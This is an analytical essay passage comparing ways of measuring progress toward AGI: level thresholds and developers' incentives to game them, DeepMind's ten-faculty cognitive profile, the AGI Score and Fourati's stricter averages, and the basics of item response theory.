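When systems are rated by level, a gradual improvement can cause a sudden change in rating. Suppose a system must match the median skilled adult on 75 of 100 tasks to be rated Competent, and one system is at the 60th percentile on 74 tasks and the 49th on the other 26. Raising one of those 26 by one percentile point would make the system Competent, while raising all of the other 74 to the 89th percentile would not change its rating. A developer who cares about the rating will work on the tasks where the system is just below the median.

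Schools have faced a similar incentive. In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) studied Chicago schools after the city began holding them accountable for how many pupils reached a proficiency standard. The weakest pupils' scores did not rise, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed. The results suggest that the choice of standard determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities.

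Thresholds also make repeated testing more valuable. The table below gives the chance that a system whose true score is below the cut-off will appear to pass, assuming independent, normally distributed noise.

| Distance of the true score below the cut-off | One attempt | Best of 3 | Best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation of noise | 16% | 40% | 99% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2% | 7% | 46% |
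| 3 standard deviations | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4% |

A developer may also want a lower level. Morris and colleagues intend each level to come with identified risks, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already attaches safeguards to its own levels. If a regulator imposed costly duties on Competent AGI, a developer whose system scored just above the threshold would have a reason to get it rated Emerging instead. If a contract depended on whether AGI existed, one party could want a higher rating and the other a lower one.

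*Performance targets* describes a related "ratchet effect" in public services, in which managers hold performance down because they expect a good result to bring a harder target next year. An AI developer could similarly understate a model's performance by testing it without its usual tools, or by publishing the worst of 27 results, which would on average be two standard deviations too low. The Levels of AGI make understatement even easier, because an evaluator can rule out a level by finding ordinary tasks that the system fails.

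### Defenses and their limits

Private test sets make it harder to train on the questions. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every question a tester sends, so a private test may stay private for only one round unless the developer agrees not to keep the questions or lets someone else run the model. Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding the kind of faults that OpenAI found in public tasks. For online tests, OpenAI recommends passwords and "canary strings" (distinctive text that lets developers filter the test out of their training data), but both depend on developers' cooperation.

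**Independent verification** can catch false reports and some faulty tests. Burnell and colleagues want a third party to audit both the tasks and the results. An auditor who sees only the final model cannot tell how many other versions the developer tried. The auditor also has to choose a harness (the software around the model), and that choice can affect the result. Outside involvement does not guarantee a fair test either, since people outside the ranked companies ran Chatbot Arena, and three engineers had checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release.

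Singh and colleagues propose that leaderboards publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. A limit would reduce the bias but not remove it, because the best of three equally good versions still scores 0.85 standard deviations too high on average. Retesting the chosen version on fresh questions would remove the bias, because the luck that helped it win would not carry over. Where neither is possible, readers can use Yang and Chen's method to calculate how many versions a developer could have tried privately before its published lead stopped being convincing. In one of their examples, the lead remains convincing if the developer tried up to 17 versions, but not if it tried 27, assuming that every pair of versions has a correlation of at least 0.56.

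**Renewing the tasks** makes old leaks less useful, and it is part of the "living" benchmark that Morris and colleagues want. But if the new tasks are harder or easier, the same level will mean different things in different years. Testers can keep some old tasks to link the versions, although those are the most likely to have leaked. Renewal also does little to prevent tuning to a format. Chatbot Arena constantly receives new prompts, yet models can still be tuned to its format.

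**Varied formats** address that problem more directly. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing each ability in several ways, such as with multiple-choice and open questions, because the quirks of one format can raise or lower a score. A developer could train on all of the formats, but the more varied they are, the closer this comes to teaching the ability itself. However, each extra format needs its own scoring method, which may have faults.

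### How much of the problem is due to levels

Defenders of levels can reply that gaming affects every published measure. The evidence supports them, since Chatbot Arena and both versions of SWE-bench report scores rather than levels, and developers still had plenty of reason to want higher scores. Replacing levels with a continuous score would not have prevented these problems.

Levels offer some protection against gaming. Suppose a level covers 40 points on a benchmark and gaming adds 3 points to every score. If systems' true scores are spread evenly across that range, only 3 in 40 systems will move up a level, whereas a table of scores would show all of them improving. But developers who know the cut-off will aim for it, so more than 3 in 40 may end up close enough for gaming to lift them over it. A level that depends on many different tests is also harder to inflate than a single score,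 but if it requires a minimum on every test, a developer who wants a lower level only has to fail one.

Levels add a reward or penalty for crossing a particular line. A regulator who imposed duties on every system that scored above 75 would create the same incentive without naming any levels. But users of a continuous score can choose different cut-offs for different purposes, so developers have no single number to aim for. A leveled scale sets the same cut-offs for everyone. It also hides how close a system is to them, unless the developer publishes the score and its margin of error.

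## Cognitive profiles: one result for each ability

A cognitive profile gives a separate result for each of several abilities and no total score, so readers can apply whatever cut-offs suit them. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one in March 2026. Three of the group, Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, had also worked on the Levels of AGI. The group presents the profile as a further step because they think existing benchmarks cover too little of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people.

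### The ten faculties

The framework divides general intelligence into ten faculties, based on research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic, and two are composite because they require a system to use several of the others together.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sounds and text |
| Generation | Producing speech, text, movements or computer commands |
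| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience, study or teaching |
| Memory | Storing information and retrieving it later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back impulses, switching approach |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions that work in a particular field |
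| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social situations and responding appropriately |

Each faculty contains narrower abilities. Memory, for example, includes factual knowledge, memory of particular events, and remembering to buy milk on reaching the store.

Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten abilities will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They leave out response speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to report it separately. A system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

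### From tasks to a profile

Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a large sample of people. For each faculty, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues require private test sets, outside audits and varied formats. They also require each task to target a specific ability, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. The tasks should range from ones people find easy to ones that test the limits of human ability, because AI systems fail at some things people find easy.

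Each faculty's result combines scores from many tasks, so testers must also decide how to weight the tasks within each faculty. Burnell and colleagues do not prescribe a method. Testers could simply aggregate the scores or use item response theory, which estimates ability and task difficulty together.

Suppose a model is 2.5 standard deviations above the human average in factual knowledge and 1 below it in each of four other memory abilities. If all five count equally, the model's overall score is 0.3 standard deviations below the human average. If factual knowledge makes up half of the test, its score is 0.75 above. The model could therefore be above or below the human median for memory, and someone who sees only the finished profile could not tell why.

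Burnell and colleagues want every result to come with an estimate of its uncertainty, which has at least three sources. Poor prompts or a narrow set of tasks can make a test uninformative. A test may lack construct validity because it measures the wrong ability or because its answers have leaked. Generative AI systems also behave partly at random, so results on the same task can vary widely between attempts. Repeating a test reduces the uncertainty from randomness, but it doesn't correct a memory test that measures something other than memory.

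### Three hypothetical systems

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the profile with three hypothetical systems. One scores below the human median on at least one faculty. They interpret such a score as a significant weakness that will probably cause trouble in some real-world settings.

Most people have a profile like this too. If the correlation between every two faculties were 0.5, only about 9 percent of people would score above the median on all ten. Burnell and colleagues write that lagging behind humans on even one faculty would clearly show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If "lagging" means scoring below the median, the same test would exclude about 91 percent of humans. The size of the shortfall has to matter too, because a person at the 45th percentile for attention can hold down most jobs, while a system at the 1st might lose track of any long task.

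Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is above the median on all ten faculties to perform well in many real-world contexts. This description reintroduces a level, which a system reaches only if it is above the median on every faculty. A system at the 51st percentile on all ten reaches it, while one at the 98th percentile on nine and the 49th on the tenth does not.

Like any strict minimum, the rule is sensitive to measurement error. If the errors are independent, a system whose true score on every faculty is one standard error above the median has only an 18 percent chance of passing all ten tests. For a 90 percent chance, its true scores would all need to be about 2.3 standard errors above the median.

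The strongest system reaches the 99th percentile on every faculty, and Burnell and colleagues say it can match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range. Arithmetic supports this, since at most 1 percent of the sample can outperform the system on any one faculty, and so at most 10 percent can outperform it on one or more of the ten. The system therefore matches or beats at least 90 percent of the sample on every faculty. The same calculation gives no such guarantee for the above-median system, because ten groups of up to 50 percent could together include everyone.

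Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even from a profile at the 99th percentile, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. Their chart illustrates a stronger case, in which the system outscores everyone in the sample on all faculties.

The results within each faculty are still ordinal because they are percentiles, so equal growth in two bars of a profile may represent very different improvements.

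### Why the percentiles differ from those in the levels

The Levels of AGI compare a system with skilled adults, while the profile uses a representative sample of adults, whether or not they have the skill. Burnell and colleagues chose this sample to capture the full range of human ability. They still require everyone in it to have an upper secondary education, because real-world work takes knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling.

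The effect of this change depends on how common a skill is. Suppose a share *s* of the sample has the skill, and everyone who has it outperforms everyone who doesn't. A system that beats a share *p* of the skilled people then beats a share 1 − *s*(1 − *p*) of the whole sample.

| Standing among people with the skill | Standing in the sample if everyone has it | If half have it | If one in ten has it |
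|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile (Competent) | 50th | 75th | 95th |
| 90th percentile (Expert) | 90th | 95th | 99th |
| 99th percentile (Exceptional) | 99th | 99.5th | 99.9th |

Conversely, if a tenth of the population specializes in a skill, a system at the 90th percentile of the whole sample may be no better than the weakest specialist, which would make it only Emerging on the older scale. The two baselines give similar results for attention, which every adult has, but can differ greatly for legal, medical or coding knowledge, which the framework places under memory.

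A system could therefore be above the median on all ten faculties without being Competent AGI, because it might fall short of the median skilled adult in many specialized fields. A system that is Competent on most tasks could also have a serious weakness in one faculty, such as attention, and so fail the profile's stricter rule.

### The Kaggle competition

Many of the tests needed for a full profile do not yet exist. Burnell and colleagues therefore announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, Google's data science platform. Entrants were asked to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps. Submissions closed on April 16, 2026, and the results were due on June 1.

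Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition built by the company's researchers. GAUGE checks how accurately a model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when it is unsure. A model can pass the first part but fail the second by reporting doubt and then answering anyway. The researchers tried GAUGE on eight models, with questions on mathematics, logic and facts.

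Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions, consists of simple games whose goals or rules may change partway through. In one game, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of the benchmark's two designers, describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. The model kept building even after writing that this had been a critical mistake.

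The run looks like a failure of cognitive flexibility, but Turn Bench is far from giving a percentile for executive functions. It had only five human testers, who found the battle games trivial. zxsimon also acknowledges that the games do not closely match practical work and that the results have not proved stable across prompts. A poor score may therefore reflect the prompt's wording as well as the model's ability.

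The competition was also in tension with the framework's call for private tests. Open-source results were part of the intended outcome, according to a summary of a talk on Kaggle's benchmarks at the AI Engineer conference. Developers can train on published tests, so the winning entries may be more useful as templates for private tests than as lasting parts of a profile.

The nocode.tech opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that an AI system had written another grand-prize entry. The piece offers no evidence beyond the commenters' impressions.

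### Profiles of real systems

No one appears to have since produced a full profile of a real system on the ten faculties. Google later released a benchmark of 544 elementary questions covering 20 basic capabilities, but Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes it as a measure of whether models answer such questions consistently. The benchmark is therefore more relevant to the randomness in a profile's results than to how a model compares with people.

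Other researchers have published partial profiles based on different lists of abilities. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) used the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, an IQ test with established human norms. In an initial assessment, the models scored at or above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and working memory, but below the 1st percentile on perceptual reasoning. An average of these scores would not reflect the models' performance in any of the three areas. The test also could not track further progress well, because the scores were so close to the top and bottom of its scale.

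*AwarenessBench* (2026) compared language models with people who had at least a secondary education, a baseline similar to the one Burnell and colleagues want. The leading models matched people on many cognitive functions but scored lower on metacognition and self-awareness. The average range of scores was 45.27 points for the models and 9.44 for the human groups. But group results tend to vary less than those of individuals, so this comparison may understate how uneven individuals' abilities are.

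### The OECD's separate levels

A profile can also rate each ability on its own scale of levels. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 to help policymakers judge what AI means for education and work. The indicators cover nine domains, each with a five-level scale, according to the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*.

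The domains include creativity and robot intelligence. Burnell and colleagues chose not to make creativity a faculty because people disagree about how to judge the quality of something new. They prefer to test abilities that contribute to it, such as producing a wide variety of ideas. So two groups that start from human abilities can still produce different lists.

With a separate scale for each domain, evaluators don't have to decide how much skill with language makes up for a robot's clumsiness. However, each level still summarizes many tasks within its domain, so readers can still confuse breadth with depth. A system at level 3 in two domains may also not be equally close to human performance in both.

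The indicators are still a beta version. The OECD finalized the published ratings in November 2024, so they predate every model released in 2025 and 2026 and give little information about current systems. The OECD plans to release the first full version once it has gathered feedback and developed a systematic procedure for updates. A slow procedure is a serious drawback for a measure of AI, but a faster one would give experts less time to check the evidence behind each rating.

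### Abilities taken from human psychology

Categories that psychologists developed for people may not suit machines. zxsimon won a prize for a test of executive functions but finds it odd to say that language models have cognitive abilities at all, since it is debatable whether they have minds.

Burnell and colleagues reply that the faculties describe what a system can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses. This is a good reply if the question is whether a system matches people. A machine that reliably remembers an appointment does what a person's memory does, even if it stores the appointment in a database. Burnell and colleagues also accept that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to AI, and they call their list a starting point.

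The reply is less convincing when someone uses a profile to predict how a system will perform at work. zxsimon notes that psychologists have decades of evidence linking people's test results to professional success, but there is little such evidence for language models. A high attention score may not predict a model's job performance the way it predicts a pilot's. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to establish these links, and say that anyone deploying a system must also test it on the actual work.

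A list of human abilities also leaves out abilities that people lack. Some AI systems can perceive their surroundings with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, or generate images directly. Results for these abilities can't be expressed as human percentiles. Burnell and colleagues leave such abilities for later versions of the framework.

They do address text, which language models receive directly instead of seeing it on a page. They treat this as an easier form of reading and say that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. LiDAR has no close human equivalent. The omission matters little for deciding whether a system matches people, but it matters a lot for estimating what the system could do beyond human ability.

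### Overlapping faculties and outside tools

Even a suitable list may contain abilities that testers cannot measure separately. Burnell and colleagues concede that this may be true of learning and memory, and suggest distinguishing them by how a system fails. A system that recalls old facts but cannot update them has a problem with learning, while one that learns something and later loses it has a problem with memory.

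A model could fail a visual puzzle on the Wechsler test because it cannot reason about the pattern or because it does not see the pattern correctly. If the model did much better when testers described the same puzzle in words, that would suggest perception was the main problem. Without such a check, a defect in perception could also lower the results for reasoning and problem solving, and the profile would show three weaknesses instead of one.

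Tools create another difficulty. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because users will encounter it in that form and developers often do not disclose how the parts work. But a system that can search the web during a test of historical knowledge can look up the answers instead of remembering them. Burnell and colleagues recommend deciding which tools to allow for each test and giving the same tools to the people in the baseline. This makes the comparison fairer, but a test that allows searching still does not measure memory.

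### The demand for a single number

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives some support for ranking AI systems by overall capability. It estimated eight capabilities for several systems and found profiles with broadly similar shapes but different overall levels. Most systems were strong in factual memory, language and social cognition, and weak in planning actions and in object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight).

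If every system's profile has the same shape, one number can rank the systems with little loss of information. But that number does not show that all of them are weak at planning, which may matter more to an employer than the ranking. The profiles could also diverge if developers begin to build systems with different strengths.

Some researchers combine the results for each ability into a single score, as *A Definition of AGI* (2025) does with its AGI Score. Burnell and colleagues provide no total, but "above the median on all ten" is short enough for a headline and could easily become a target. A developer whose system passed on nine faculties would then work mainly on the tenth. This would be good if the test for that faculty were valid, because the developer would be fixing the system's worst weakness. If the test were poor, the system could pass without that weakness being fixed, and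 would then appear to have none left.

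## Composite scores: averaging abilities into one number

A composite score reduces a cognitive profile to a single number. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, proposed one for AGI in *A Definition of AGI*. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at using them. The paper's AGI Score runs from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 percent means AGI.

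### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the model over more than a century by applying factor analysis to many kinds of cognitive test. They use factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who remember word lists well also tend to remember stories well, whether or not they can rotate shapes in their heads, the two memory tests probably draw on an ability that the shape test does not.

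The model has three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities (such as induction and spatial scanning) at the bottom, broad abilities (such as reasoning and processing speed) in the middle, and the general factor *g* at the top. Designers of almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests have followed the model, explicitly or implicitly. The AGI Score uses the lower two layers but replaces *g* with a plain sum.

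### From tasks to a score

The AGI Score has ten domains worth 10 points each, divided among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for instance, has five areas worth 2 points each. A system earns both science points if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology. It usually shows proficiency by scoring 5, the top mark, on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take, without having memorized the answers. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 in general knowledge, losing one point in culture.

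Weights within a domain can be unequal. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation, so it scored 7 out of 10.

A domain score stops at 10, so a system with superhuman mathematics scores no higher than one that meets the paper's standard. That standard is high. A mark of 5 often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better among those who take the exam, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 percent represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which is more than having a college degree.

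The score relies less on fixed benchmarks than most measures do. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, give examples, and usually treat a good benchmark result as necessary but not sufficient. They also recommend rephrasing questions to catch memorized answers. These choices make the score harder to game but leave more to the grader's judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to produce different estimates for the same model.

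| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating information | 2 | 4 |
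| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

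Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. One sample task is to summarize the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before.

Some of GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4 comes from its ability to handle images and sound. The version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested could handle neither, so it scored zero on visual processing, auditory processing, and every part of working memory except text. These are worth 28 points in total, and GPT-5 scored 12 of them, two fifths of its lead.

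In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd predicted that GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran in an agentic harness, but he doubted that it would reach 100 percent. Anyone can grade a model, so readers of a newer score would need to know who graded it and which tools the model could use.

### Compensability

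Compensability is the degree to which strength in one ability can offset weakness in another in a combined score. The AGI Score allows a lot of it because a point counts the same in every domain. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage would score 90 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this system would have a form of amnesia that severely limited it, and they recommend reporting the profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest components, which is hard to reconcile with adding up domain scores.

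The total also mixes breadth with depth, as a level does. A system that scored 57 percent in every domain would have the same AGI Score as GPT-5, which has full marks in two domains and zero in another.

However, strong domains cannot make up for weak ones at 100 percent, because that score requires full marks in every domain. The choice of average therefore affects how far a system appears to be from AGI, but not what counts as AGI. Compensation is also limited near 100 percent. A system that scores above 95 percent has lost fewer than five points in total, so it must have more than half marks in every domain.

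### Fourati's stricter average

Fares Fourati of KAUST, a Saudi university, argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain. He points out that human abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and people with extreme imbalances tend to be impaired rather than highly intelligent. He therefore replaces the plain average with the generalized mean:

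AGIₚ = [(1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ^*p*]^(1/*p*)

Here *n* is the number of domains, *s*ᵢ is the percentage score in domain *i*, and *p* sets how much high scores can offset low ones. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

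Suppose a system scores 90 percent in one domain and 10 percent in another. Its arithmetic mean is 50, its geometric mean is √(90 × 10) = 30, and its harmonic mean is 2/(1/90 + 1/10) = 18. A system that scores 50 percent in both domains has a mean of 50 by all three measures.

Fourati considers the arithmetic mean too generous and the harmonic mean too harsh, since it can fall close to zero for any uneven profile. His main measure averages over the whole range between them. It is the area under the curve of AGIₚ, divided by the width of the range:

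AGI_AUC = (1/2) ∫ AGIₚ d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

| Measure | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-4, as Fourati reports it | GPT-5, as Fourati reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 50% | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Area under the curve | 31.5% | 7% | 24% |

### The effect of one zero

A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero. GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage, so Fourati replaces the zero with a very small number, called a floor. The result depends heavily on the floor. With the domain scores from *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5's geometric mean across the ten domains is 38.6 × *f*^(1/10), where *f* is the floor as a percentage. The figures below are recalculated from those scores and do not appear in Fourati's paper.

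| Floor for long-term memory storage | Geometric mean | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 15% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 28% |
| 1% | 39% | 36% |

Raising the floor from 0.0001 percent to 1 percent more than doubles GPT-5's geometric mean, even though a system that retains 1 percent of what an educated adult would is still useless at remembering things.

Fourati's own figure of 16 percent comes from slightly different inputs, since his arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58 percent instead of 57. An extra ten percentage points in working memory, for instance, would produce both of his figures. His paper is also unclear about the floor, which it sets at 10⁻⁶, because the main formula uses scores from 0 to 100 while the appendix uses fractions from 0 to 1. His results match the appendix scale, where the floor equals 0.0001 percent. The main formula's scale would give a geometric mean of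 about 10 percent.

The published scores are too coarse to determine which floor is right. They use whole points, so the smallest possible increase in GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage is one point out of ten. That point would raise its arithmetic mean from 57 to 58 percent and, with the smallest floor in the table, its geometric mean from 15 to 49 percent.

The score also depends on the range of *p*. With that floor, GPT-5 averages about 45 percent for values of *p* between 0 and 1 but only about 1 percent for values between −1 and 0, so its final score is close to half of 45 percent. Fourati has reasons for including negative values, but no evidence that they should make up exactly half of the range.

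He also argues that the domain scores are inflated because Hendrycks and colleagues add up points within each domain. When he instead combines the parts of on-the-spot reasoning with a weighted geometric mean, GPT-5's score for that domain falls from 70 to 19 percent. Most of the drop comes from a zero on adaptation, a one-point part whose example is a card-sorting test. If that zero were raised to 1 percent, the domain score would be 48 percent.

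### What the stricter score establishes

Fourati's measure shows that GPT-5's score of 57 percent depends heavily on strengths offsetting weaknesses. Any version of the generalized mean with *p* below 1 gives a lower score. But the measure does not show that 24 percent is the correct score, since a different floor or range would produce a different one.

The stricter measure also doesn't change how the two models rank. GPT-5 is at least as good as GPT-4 in all ten domains and better in seven, so its composite score is higher for any *p* at which neither composite is zero. Only the estimated gap between them changes, and that gap is the part of the result most sensitive to the floor.

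The choice of mean matters more when neither model leads on every test. Fourati also applied his method to 17 benchmarks for which Google had published results. On these benchmarks, GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 against 42.3). The reversal comes mostly from one test of how well models understand computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 percent and Claude 36.2 percent. No score is zero, so the reversal does not depend on a floor value. Someone choosing between the two models would still have to decide how much weakness at understanding screens should count.

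Gemini 3 Pro scored 67 percent on the same 17 benchmarks by the area-under-the-curve measure. This score can't be compared with GPT-5's 24 percent, because none of the benchmarks tests memory across sessions. Only weaknesses that the tests cover can lower a strict average. Fourati warns of this problem and says a system that lacks an essential faculty should not be described as having reached any given fraction of AGI.

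As evidence for his measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, are closer to 24 percent than to 58 percent. GPT-5 scored about 10 or 18 percent, depending on the version. He also compares GPT-4's 7 percent with its score of roughly 6 percent on a different reasoning benchmark. These matches are weak evidence, because a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its designers made it. If ARC-AGI-2 had included a larger share of very hard puzzles, GPT-5's score would have been further from 24 percent with the same abilities.

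Probably no single value of *p* suits every purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers use a long context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) to make up for missing long-term memory. This can work well for an afternoon's programming, but they say it fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Strong working memory therefore offsets weak long-term storage only on shorter tasks. An employer could reasonably let strengths offset weaknesses more when choosing a model for short tasks than when choosing one to manage a project.

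### Equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weight every domain equally to prioritize breadth, but concede that other weightings could be reasonable. If each domain could count for between 5 and 15 percent of the total, GPT-5's score could range from 43.5 to 70.5 percent, and GPT-4's from 15.5 to 38.5 percent. GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 with any of these weightings, but whether its score exceeds 50 percent depends on the weights.

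The list of domains also sets weights indirectly. Three of the ten domains concern memory, so memory makes up 30 percent of the score, whereas it is one of ten faculties in DeepMind's list. Social ability has no domain of its own, although several domains include parts of it.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the framework a major improvement over narrow leaderboards but objects that equal weights can give very different failures the same score. A system gets 9 points from two domains whether it scores 90 percent on speed and zero on long-term memory storage, or 90 percent on knowledge and zero on speed. Reynolds argues that the system with no score for memory storage lacks something essential to general intelligence, while the one with no score for speed is merely slow.

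A defender could give storage more weight, but strengths elsewhere could still offset a zero. Requiring a minimum score in storage would prevent that. A minimum fits Reynolds's objection better than a stricter average does, because the generalized mean still treats all domains alike and would penalize a zero on speed just as heavily. But someone would have to justify which domains are essential, and the answer may depend on what the system is used for. Slow reactions matter little for writing a report but could make a voice assistant unusable.

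Reynolds also criticizes testing each system only once. This is a particular problem for long-term memory, since a system that remembers a conversation the next day may have forgotten it a month later.

### A human model applied to machines

The CHC model describes which abilities vary separately among people. The same abilities may not vary separately among machines, and a test may not measure the same thing in both. Aguilera Briones makes this point about measurement invariance, which means that a given score reflects the same ability in every group that takes the test. Standardized instructions make a test repeatable, but they don't establish its invariance or construct validity for AI systems. The CHC model's long research record also provides no support for later decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines and weight the results.

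Visual puzzles show the problem. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and Laura Hiscott report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a picture-based IQ test. When the models received the same problems as text, the best of them scored 15 to 40 points higher and outperformed most people. An engineer also found that enlarging the puzzles in ARC-AGI, another visual test, greatly reduced models' scores even though the logic was the same.

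Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the remaining weakness is probably in perception rather than reasoning. If so, poor vision lowers GPT-5's scores in reasoning, visual processing, working memory and speed, and the sum counts this one defect several times. Fixing it could then raise the AGI Score sharply and look like progress on several separate abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that, like DeepMind's profile, their score is meant to compare systems with people. They also acknowledge that abilities depend on each other and that many tests draw on several at once. Their reply is a good defense of the list and of the 100 percent mark, which a system cannot reach with a defect in any tested ability. It justifies scores between 0 and 100 percent less well, because overlapping tests give some defects more weight than others.

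A list based on human test batteries may also miss abilities that almost all people have and that psychologists rarely need to test. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* describes a language model that made a change its user had requested, then called the change a very bad idea when asked for its opinion. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives a customer the haircut she asked for and then tells her it looks awful. It argues that language models lack something most people have, though nobody has defined precisely what. Todd similarly guesses that a score of 100 percent would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. Neither offers a test that would settle the matter, but if they are right, even a perfect score would overstate how close a system is to a person.

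### What "57 percent" means

Khoja and Hiscott interpret GPT-5's score as "roughly halfway to AGI". This is correct as a count of points, but it holds for time or effort only if the remaining points are about as hard to earn as the earlier ones.

GPT-5 gained 30 points on GPT-4 in about two and a half years. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another three and a half years. But 23 of those 43 are in long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 made no progress over GPT-4. The 30-point gain came entirely from other domains, two of which are already at their maximum score.

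The remaining points may also be easier than the earlier ones. Khoja and Hiscott review each gap and expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of them. For example, they note that Anthropic's models invented facts much less often than GPT-5, which suggests that retrieval can improve with existing methods. They think the exception, long-term memory storage, needs a breakthrough comparable to the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024, but not a completely new approach to AI. It accounts for 10 of the remaining 43 points and, they think, most of the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive.

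In October 2025, Khoja estimated a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model that scores above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast, but he gave no new scores. The forecast depends on his judgment of each gap, which can't be read from the total score of 57 percent.

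## Ability scales derived from task difficulty

A composite score does not show how hard the tasks were. Two models that each solve half the problems on different tests get the same score, even if one test is school arithmetic and the other is research problems. Item response theory addresses this by estimating ability and difficulty together on one scale. It comes from educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had taken different exams.

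### How item response theory works

The two-parameter logistic model gives the chance *P* that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. If *θ* and *b* are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. The discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty.

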